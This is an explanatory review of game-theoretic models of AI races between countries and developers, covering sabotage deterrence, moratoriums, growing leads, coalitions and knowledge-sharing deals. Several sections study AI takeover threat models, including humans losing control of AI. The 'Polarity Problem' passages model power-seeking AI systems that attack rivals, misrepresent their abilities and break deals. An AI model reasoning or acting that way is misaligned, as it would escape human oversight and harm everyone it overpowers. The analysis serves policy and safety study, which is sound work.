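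Abraham and colleagues show that a long wait for AGI makes cooperation easy to sustain if joint restraint is more profitable than joint acceleration in the meantime. If joint acceleration is more profitable, a long wait makes cooperation harder. At h = 10%, the countries expect nine rounds without AGI, so if joint acceleration earned each of them 1 more per round than joint restraint, each would gain 9 and lose 8, and both would prefer to race. Since AI companies make money by releasing better models, acceleration seems at least as likely as restraint to be the more profitable choice.

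The model also holds h fixed, so acceleration affects who builds AGI but not when, and going slowly gives safety research no extra time.

### From mutual sabotage to shared danger

The two countries in Root's games choose between cooperation and sabotage. He starts with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which they sabotage each other, and then adds decisive weapons, repetition, pre-emptive strikes and finally a shared danger that builds up. The first three additions make competition worse, and only the last creates conditions for cooperation.

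In an example with invented payoffs, two countries get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they sabotage each other, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. If AGI produces what Root calls "wonder weapons", the lone saboteur might instead get 6 and its victim −2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival rises from 1 to 3, as does the loss from cooperating with a saboteur instead of sabotaging it in return.

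Repetition normally makes cooperation easier, because each country can threaten permanent retaliation. The threat works if the chance of another round is at least one in three with the original payoffs, or at least 60% with the weapons. Root nevertheless finds that repetition adds to the instability, for example because a country can carry an advantage from one round into the next, leaving its victim less and less able to retaliate.

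A pre-emptive strike is the extreme case. If it disarms the victim, the striker can keep receiving a payoff of 6 each round, so no number of future rounds will deter the strike.

The final addition is the cumulative risk of misuse, misalignment or proliferation. If every round of sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by more than 3, a lone saboteur gets less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, even if nobody can punish it. Cooperation can then be stable, although mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium. Root thinks such risks could create conditions for cooperation in support of nonproliferation.

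### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Both RAND games treat the countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead model a frontrunner and a laggard that each race towards superintelligence or pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, works like enmity in the Armstrong model: a safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
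- The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, C, falls on both countries. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The *uncertainty*, σ, reduces the effect of the capability gap on who wins.

A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that wins after pausing causes none. If both choose the same strategy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Let r be the rival's chance of winning in that case. A country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least

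(W/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))r − 1,

and it prefers to pause even if its rival races when C is at least

(0.85W/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)r − 1.

These formulas give the following outcomes for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | C above 8.9 |
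| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: only the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both countries pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. At C = 2, the laggard finds the better chance worth the danger, while the frontrunner would rather pause. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Similarly, Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. To get an agreement, he thinks, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. A smaller winner's advantage, W, would also help. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting W to 0.7 lowers the value of C at which the laggard will join a pause from 3.6 to 2.2.

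In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause becomes possible at C = 1.6 when the countries are exactly level, but only at C = 2.8 when one has a small lead, because a country that is slightly behind has less to lose by gambling. This complicates their claim that the urge to pre-empt is strongest when the countries are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is. The model partly supports this, but level rivals may need a lot of trust to pause. Each must think the other at least 79% likely to pause at C = 2, though 20% is enough at C = 5.

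When the rivals are evenly matched, either reducing W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 lowers the cost at which a pause becomes possible from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in the formulas the two countries' chances of winning always sum to 100%, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. A high σ is therefore like low decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

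Development continues during the model's "moratorium". When both countries pause, one of them still wins, with a perfectly safe system. The model therefore supports slower development with full precautions, and it assumes those precautions work. Pausing would be less attractive if it removed only part of the danger but slowed a country just as much.

Governments act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, mostly in Western countries, but it does not show whether any government puts C above 1.6.

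### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other for fear of retaliation. They regard MAIM as the default situation between AI powers. If they are right, no country dares to pull far ahead, and a few rivals stay roughly level without a treaty.

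Both countries carry out sabotage in Root's first game, whereas in MAIM the threat of sabotage should make it unnecessary. The threat works only if a country that holds back can expect not to be sabotaged, because otherwise it has no reason to hold back.

Sabotage also has to be likely enough to succeed. Suppose a country would gain 50 from a successful breakaway and lose 30 if sabotage stopped it. The country holds back only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 62.5% chance of stopping the breakaway. To stop it, the rival must notice in time, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has, the combined chance is 73%, which is enough to deter the country. At 80% each, the combined chance is only 51%.

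*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly treats stability as dependent on how well countries can see each other's progress, whether they can sabotage it, and how quickly a project could break out. Weak security lets rivals watch each other, which may make deterrence more stable, but it also makes models easier to steal.

Experts disagree about whether the threat of sabotage is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that it is not, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a well-resourced state could plausibly halt work at a particular data centre almost immediately, and that no country can currently prevent this. Both could be right, since stopping work at one site is much easier than stopping a national programme spread over many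 sites.

A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project may still decide not to. If sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war that would reduce the saboteur's payoff by 300, the expected loss is 30. Suppressing the project is worth that risk if it has a 50% chance of giving the rival a dominance that would reduce the saboteur's payoff by 100, an expected loss of 50, but not if the chance is 20%, an expected loss of 20. Doubts about whether AGI would bring dominance therefore weaken deterrence as well as the case for racing. The threat of sabotage becomes more credible as a project nears success, but by then there may be little time to act.

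To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder, a graded series of responses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the responses should increase in severity gradually, and that states should know which violations will trigger a response and how to de-escalate. Even a clear ladder could fail if a state mistook ordinary progress for a bid for dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. However, they see MAIM as at best a temporary solution that depends on shared beliefs and could escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last indefinitely either. If better methods let a country break out faster, its rivals would have less time to respond. A threat to sabotage bids for dominance also does little to stop two countries from advancing side by side towards an unsafe system, unless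 each treats the danger itself as a reason for sabotage.

Another option is to make losing the race less damaging. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to avoid strategic disaster however AGI development turns out. Such preparation could also slow the race, though they do not present it as a way to do so. In the first RAND example, raising the second mover's payoff from 40 to 70 would reduce the value of accelerating from 12 to 6. At c = 8, that turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

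### Which game the United States and China are playing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts safety work to the minimum. The paper attributes this to defeat by a rival being an immediate threat, while misalignment is a future one. But the result follows almost directly from the definition of security, under which a catastrophe does not make a country less secure.

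The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the catastrophe into account but, like *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger will not deter countries from racing for a prize that only the winner gets. This argument holds only if the danger exists whether or not a given country races.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), see a stag hunt instead, in which cooperation brings trade and helps both countries avoid dangerous mistakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. In a stag hunt, the case for restraint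 depends heavily on this verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs implied by the case for racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Technical progress on alignment would not by itself prevent misuse or a preventive war, and the political agreements that might prevent these take time. They therefore lower the payoff from joint racing to 1.

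This change alone does not remove the incentive to race, because racing still gives a country 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against one that races. Self-interest favours restraint only if the payoff from racing alone also falls below 3. That could happen if racing alone seriously endangers the racer, or if winning is worth less than racers expect.

Several experts doubt that winning the race would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a small lead might not be enough for dominance and that rivals could catch up by stealing a model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the first country to build AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the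 mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If so, a country that lost the race could still deter an attack.

The two governments may also judge the danger differently. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese policymakers worry less about runaway AI than about political and social instability, and seem to think that self-accelerating AI is still far off. He sees limited signs that this is changing, particularly on cybersecurity.

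Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk alike, but their payoffs can also model disagreement. Suppose the United States puts the cost of acceleration at 20 and China puts it at 8. China then accelerates whatever the United States does. The United States would hold back if China did, but it expects China to accelerate, so it does too. Both countries would still prefer joint restraint to this outcome. With these numbers, persuading the United States that AI is even more dangerous would change nothing unless its estimate also influenced China's.

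### What treating a country as one player hides

All of these games assume that a government can choose the pace of its entire AI industry. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are in several overlapping races. A government might want to pause while each of its companies wants to get ahead of the others. It can then keep a promise to a foreign rival only to the extent that it controls those companies.

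In Sytsma and Moon's RAND study, each state decides how closely to oversee its own industry before the international game begins. A state that cannot see what its companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying with an agreement. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the country with more to lose from transparency. Restraint can also fail if one state merely doubts that the other will be transparent. Sytsma and Moon recommend licensing, audits and registers of computing power, and suggest that a country might help its rival build such oversight.

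Governments are divided and temporary. Roussel and colleagues note that a US administration faces an election every four years, which can lead it to put a short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. Grim-trigger strategies need a threat or promise to last until AGI arrives, possibly through several changes of government.

Treating all of a country's AI activity as one choice also hides the split between development and deployment. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading their use. A country that gains mainly from adoption has a relatively high second-mover payoff, and so has less reason to race to be first, even if it invests heavily in AI.

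A pause between two countries could therefore be stable whether each has a single national project or, say, a dozen firms under common limits, because these games model each country as one player. A single project would make that assumption more realistic, because the government would directly control the pace. But a rival might also see the project as a bid for dominance, which would provoke sabotage under MAIM.

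## Models of whether a leader pulls away or is caught

Most of the two-country games take the gap between rivals as given, but it may change over several years. If it keeps growing, the leader may gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower or permanently outpace everyone else. An arrangement between several developers would then be replaced by the dominance of one.

### Growing and shrinking leads

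A developer with better AI can use it to speed up its own research. It may also attract more users, whose data helps improve its models, and earn more money to spend on computing power. All of this widens its lead. Followers narrow the lead by copying the leader's methods, building on published weights, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets.

As an illustration, let G be the lead in months, s the yearly rate at which a lead adds to itself, and c the yearly rate at which followers close it:

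yearly change in G = (s − c)G.

The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will last. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a six-month lead shrinks to about 2.4 months after three years. With the two rates swapped, it grows to about 15 months.

Followers may also survive without ever catching up. If the leader outspends them by enough to add three months to its lead each year, the lead in the shrinking case settles at ten months instead of falling to zero.

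Copying helps a follower less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that if a leader stops, its follower needs longer to catch up than the original lead suggests. The paper uses a scenario in which the lead is four to eight months and catching up takes about twelve. A six-month lead takes twelve months to close if copying initially provides about 80% of the follower's progress and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed. A leader that waits for its rival, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, might have to wait twice as long as it expected.

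Exchanging ideas can also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares closed laboratories, where AI mainly speeds up their own research, with an open ecosystem where improvements spread. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.5 further improvements at the same developer, too few for progress to sustain itself. If it also leads to 0.15 at each of four other developers, the total is 1.1, and progress across the group becomes self-sustaining. An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could therefore happen without a single leader.

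### When an economic lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the gap in technology, deployment and hardware between two economic blocs. An accompanying article notes that earlier leads, such as Britain's in machinery, eroded as others imitated the leader. Sytsma identifies conditions under which a lead in AGI would grow instead.

A lead can grow even if better AI does not directly speed up the leader's research, because better technology encourages wider deployment, which provides experience that improves the technology. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps start equal, and each would shrink at 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other each year, both still shrink. At 30%, both double about every seven years.

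A shortage of chips and data centres slows this process but can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware, it can deploy more AI, learn more and earn still more. Easier borrowing helps the leader pull away faster, while slow investment delays this.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gap eventually closed in only about a fifth of them, while the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. For example, the rate at which a technology gap changes by itself ranged from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so about five eighths of the simulations included self-reinforcing research from the start.

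Nearly 80% of the simulations with self-reinforcing research reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Whether a leader pulls away therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up the leader's research faster than its discoveries spread.

Whether a follower can still respond also depends on whether research is self-reinforcing. Sytsma simulates a follower that restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevent the 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6% of those with it. Acting earlier helps in both sets of cases.

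The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. Its equations also allow a widening gap to grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, it could instead settle at a very large but finite size.

### Dominance, preventive war or loss of control

In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the case in which the lead grows. They assume that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, so that the quality of a country's best AI determines both its rate of progress and its military strength. They also assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous development. Superpowers then race for a system that would give them a decisive advantage, which leads to one of three outcomes:

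- One superpower achieves lasting global dominance.
- A superpower that expects to lose attacks first and starts a major war.
- Humans lose control of the AI, which leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI that escaped human control might become the dominant power. The first and third outcomes could therefore both end with a single dominant power, but that power would be human only in the first.

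The risk of a preventive attack depends on timing. In an invented example, the laggard would lose 100 if the leader became dominant and 50 if they went to war. An attack is worthwhile for the laggard if it would prevent an average loss of more than 50.

| Stage of the race | Chance that the leader will become dominant | Chance that an attack would stop it | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
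| Early | 40% | 90% | 36 |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 64 |
| Late | 95% | 30% | 28.5 |

The laggard attacks only in the middle stage, when its defeat is likely but still preventable. Amadori and colleagues expect an attack if progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide how far it has come. Secrecy might therefore let a leader get through this stage without being attacked, although it makes pacing harder to sustain.

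A leader could instead try to make its victory less threatening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways the United States could do this, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of its AI models. If such measures halved the laggard's expected loss from 100 to 50, it would no longer attack at any stage in the example. But the laggard would have to believe that the leader could not reverse the measures after winning.

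*Middle powers*, which are too weak to compete in the race, have few good options in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to develop their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat is hard to use against gradual progress because it is unclear which step should trigger a response, and the response cannot be increased in small steps.

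A middle power may therefore ally itself with a superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would have a 24% chance of success.

The three outcomes follow from assumptions that are open to doubt. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that research stolen from an American superintelligence project could help rivals keep pace. Fearon argues that better AI might also fail to overcome nuclear deterrence. Amadori and colleagues themselves treat a plateau in AI progress as a separate case, in which they do not predict a single winner but still expect middle powers to lose influence if foreign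 companies automate much of their economies.

### Attack, delay and defence

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, asks whether one AI system or several will hold power. The players are autonomous, power-seeking AI systems, not the companies or governments that built them. In the simplest version, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to prepare a defence in time. The first system ends up alone if

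attack time < laggard's delay + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. A laggard 15 days behind finishes its defence on day 18 and survives. If it is 40 days behind, its defence is not ready until day 43, so it loses.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let these times vary at random. If the average attack time is 30 days and the average defence time is three, with modest variation, the chance of a single survivor is only 0.3% when the average delay is 15 days. By the same calculation, the chance rises to 50% at 27 days and about 75% at 30, so a difference of a few days near the tipping point can decide how many powers remain.

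They give some reasons to expect a single survivor. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in a computer system, while the defender has to find and fix most of them. This favours attack when both sides invest little, though heavy investment may favour defence. A fast attack is also more likely to succeed if there are few competitors or progress comes in jumps, because the next most capable system may then be far behind.

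The time a new system takes to become capable of attacking or defending does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues instead that the shape of this process matters. Suppose progress is slow for nine months and then reaches superintelligence in three more. A project with a six-month lead would finish while its rival still had three months of slow progress ahead of it. The rival would survive in the simple model if its defence was ready in time, but in Bostrom's account the gap in ability at that moment could be enough to defeat it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of progress would matter if the odds of victory depended on relative capability.

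### Why more rivals can deter an attack

In later versions of the model, a system attacks only if it expects to benefit. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 40 because retaliation is weak, the threshold falls to about 33%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect systems to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

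Systems that do not know whether they are ahead are more cautious. A laggard's attack succeeds only if its attack time plus its delay is shorter than the leader's defence time, which is much harder. If a leader would have a 90% chance of success and a laggard none, a system that thought it was equally likely to be either would put its own chance at 45%.

More rivals also make attacking less attractive, because the attacker must defeat all of them to rule alone. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each rival and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all five is 59%. That is slightly too low to justify attacking if a failed attack is worth 0. The deterrent effect would be weaker if all five systems shared the same weakness.

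These results may not fully apply to AI developers, because a company usually cannot destroy a competitor, and a government might reject an attack that a power-seeking AI would choose. The number of AI systems can also differ from the number of developers, since one project could release several systems with different goals, and many companies could deploy copies of one model that act together.

The model also rules out bargaining because, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, AI systems could misrepresent their abilities and break any deal once they became stronger. If the systems could make binding agreements, the leader might gain more from trade than from attack, so several systems would be more likely to survive. Companies and governments already have contracts, courts and treaties, although these may be of little use against a state with a decisive advantage.

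### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a single project could come to rule the world without planning to. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls a superintelligence that nobody else can match. The board might then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building their own systems. It could also choose to share power, for example by publishing the weights.

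An AI project is more likely to become a world government if progress is fast, continues for a long time and depends little on outsiders. A company is the least likely to do so, because its home government can watch it and take control by force. A national project faces no such authority, but other countries could demand access to its models by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that includes the main chip-producing countries would be harder to check in this way. Forethought considers the scenario speculative but serious enough to plan for.

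### Why followers may keep catching up

The opposing view is that followers will stay close to the leader without winning the race. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly match the frontier within months. He thinks the United States and China are racing for first place, but that other countries can get the AI they need without building frontier models. For a country that only wants to use good AI, a model released a few months after the leader's may be good enough.

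Späth adds that this pattern holds only "for now". Its future depends on whether leading firms can stop others from reproducing their models cheaply. The release models suggest that leaders have good reason to keep their best systems closed.

A constant delay could also matter more if progress speeds up. If AI capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every two months, the same delay leaves it with an eighth. The leader would then be pulling away in capability even though the gap in months had not changed.

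Countries with equally good models can still have unequal power, because a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Open weights therefore spread access to AI more evenly than the ability to use it on a large scale.

### When several powers can last

Several powers can last if followers catch up faster than the leader's existing advantage widens its lead, or if the gap settles at a size the leader cannot exploit. A stable ten-month lead might be harmless if an attack takes two years to prepare, but decisive if it takes two months. Credible deterrence (see the previous section) can protect even a follower too far behind to catch up.

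If the lead keeps growing and nothing stops the leader from using it, an arrangement with a few players will eventually give way to dominance by one. If a three-year lead were decisive, a six-month lead growing at the rate in the first illustration would reach that size in about six years. Starting with a three-month lead instead would add only about 2.3 years, so keeping rivals close at the start would delay dominance but not prevent it.

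Development limits that applied to all developers could make the arrangement last if they slowed the leader's self-improvement while followers continued to catch up. They would need to cover AI used inside the leading laboratories as well as released products, because a lead can grow through internal research alone. They would also have to take effect before any developer expected its lead to become decisive, because the threat of a renewed race would no longer deter that developer.

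Governments could also reduce the number of players before any developer pulls ahead. Forethought expects that if a private company is about to build the first AGI, its government will probably take over. Several competing companies could then become one national project, even if none had a decisive advantage over the others.

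## Coalitions and shared gains: which groupings hold together

Developers or countries could also agree to limit development. With more than two players, some can join such an agreement while others stay outside and benefit from the members' restraint. A *stable coalition* is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Why cartels and treaties tend to stay small

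This idea of stability comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the members. A member may still prefer to stay, because leaving would lower the price for every firm, including itself.

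d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. Starting from one firm, others join one at a time for as long as joining pays, and the process stops at a stable size. In their example, that size is three, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties, which no third party can enforce. In an example of his approach published by the UN food agency FAO, ten identical countries decide how much to cut pollution. Each country's cuts benefit all ten, and signatories choose the cuts that are best for their group. Each country gets 3,800 without a treaty and 20,000 if all ten sign, but the treaty is stable with only three signatories. The three get 4,600 each and the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. A fourth country would get only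 5,600 by signing, less than the 6,200 it gets outside, so it stays out. The three-country treaty achieves about 12% of the gain that all ten could achieve by signing.

The stable number of members depends on the payoffs, and in other versions of the model it ranges from none to all. With many countries, however, a treaty either attracts few of them or achieves little. One country's departure does each remaining member little harm, so the members have little reason to respond harshly. Barrett reached a similar conclusion in a repeated game that rules out threats the countries would rather renegotiate than carry out. The grim triggers in the two-country games can be criticised as threats of this kind, because permanent racing also hurts the country doing the punishing.

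No published model appears to apply this stability test to AI developers. LaCroix and Mohseni come close by modelling groups that succeed only if enough members cooperate, much as some treaties need a minimum number of ratifications. But their players copy successful strategies and do not decide whether to leave a coalition. Han and colleagues study safety pledges, but only between two developers at a time. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) analyses the stability of coalitions of AI agents, not of the organisations that build them. A simplified version of the treaty model, with invented numbers, can show what might happen.

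### Ten developers and a coalition of three

Suppose ten developers each decide whether to hold back. A developer that holds back gives up 2.5 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A developer acting alone would lose 1.5 on balance by holding back. Members of a coalition do what is best for them as a group, so they hold back only if there are at least three of them.

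| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

A member that leaves a coalition of three loses 0.5, because the other two then stop holding back, but a member that leaves a coalition of four gains 1.5, because the other three keep holding back. Restraint therefore lasts only in a coalition of three, although all ten developers would be much better off if they all held back. Even a coalition of three might never form, because the first two members gain nothing until a third joins.

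This calculation assumes that a member expects no further departures after its own. In a coalition of six, one departure would lead to others until three members remained, so the first to leave would end up with 3 instead of 3.5. If members foresee this, a coalition of six is stable. A coalition of nine is also stable, because one departure would shrink it to six and leave the first to go with 6 instead of 6.5. A coalition of ten is unstable, because the remaining nine would stay together and the member that left would get 9.

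### Penalties, rewards and cheating

Coalition members could also penalise outsiders, for example by restricting trade with them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several treaty proposals. In one, an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict AI trade with the rest.

Once three developers are holding back, joining them lowers another developer's payoff by 1.5. A penalty above 1.5 on developers outside the coalition therefore makes joining worthwhile at every coalition size, and the coalition grows to ten. If the penalty is 2, a developer that leaves the full coalition gets 7 instead of 7.5. A benefit that only members receive, such as access to chips, would have the same effect if it were worth more than 1.5.

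Penalties are harder to use if they also hurt the members. Suppose each member loses 0.2 for every outsider it penalises. In a coalition of three, each member would lose 1.4 by penalising the seven outsiders, which is more than it gains from the coalition. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to attract a fifth member, but only 1.5 to attract the tenth. A coalition that relies on sanctions is therefore hardest to sustain when it is small.

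A developer can also join and then cheat by racing in secret, which would gain it 1.5 if the others kept holding back. If inspectors catch half of the cheats but wrongly accuse a tenth of the honest members, the fine has to exceed 3.75 to deter cheating. Honest members then expect to lose about 0.4 each to mistaken fines, so the penalty for staying outside has to rise from 1.5 to about 1.9. Better inspections would make it easier to attract members and to keep them honest.

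### When one outsider can cause the catastrophe

So far, each developer that holds back has removed a tenth of the danger. Suppose instead that any developer can cause the catastrophe alone. Restraint is then worth 10 to each developer if all ten hold back, and nothing otherwise.

A full coalition is now stable without penalties, because a member that left would get 0 instead of 7.5. But a coalition of nine achieves nothing, and its members lose 2.5 each. The game is now a ten-player stag hunt. A developer should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all nine others will. If the other nine decide independently, each has to be at least 86% likely to hold back for the chance to be that high.

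One developer that is less worried, or more eager to win, can break up this arrangement. If it loses 12 by holding back and gains only 10 in return, it will refuse. The other nine could make up the difference by paying it about 0.22 each. But any developer could then pretend to be reluctant, and the others would each pay up to 7.5 to keep it in the arrangement.

The original example fits dangers that grow with the number of careless developers, such as misuse of widely sold models, and a partial coalition is useful against these. If the main danger is that somebody builds a superintelligence nobody can control, a partial coalition may only delay the catastrophe until an outsider catches up.

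### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader may be able to secure a laggard's restraint by offering knowledge in return. The preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares such a deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and inspects these countries' nuclear facilities.

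In the model, two states do research that may lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner receives a lasting benefit and the loser suffers a lasting loss. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. Each discovery along the way is useful, but research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps its final discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

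Whether the deal lasts depends on how far the laggard is behind. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth more, it may keep researching however far behind it is, and the deal may then work only at intermediate gaps. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather stop sharing. Both keep to the deal only when the gap is two.

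Lower stakes do not necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing to a quarter in the same example, the deal failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing when cash payments would fail. If the leader made regular payments to the laggard to do nothing, the leader would pull further ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing while it still could, so the leader might never start paying. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

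The deal can sometimes work even if one side cannot check whether the other is complying. When the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply if transformative AI is far off or accidents are common or damaging, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at regular intervals. This sometimes works, but bad luck can end the deal because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing left to share from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager examine these two problems separately, so their results do not show that the deal would survive if neither side could check the other.

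The nuclear case offers some support. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to a ban that gave them nothing in return, and the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to guarantees of civilian assistance. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that there are other reasons for this, including security guarantees from allies, and that some evidence suggests civilian assistance makes countries more likely to pursue weapons. This problem could be worse for AI because, in their model, the shared discoveries are steps towards the breakthrough that the laggard has promised not to pursue.

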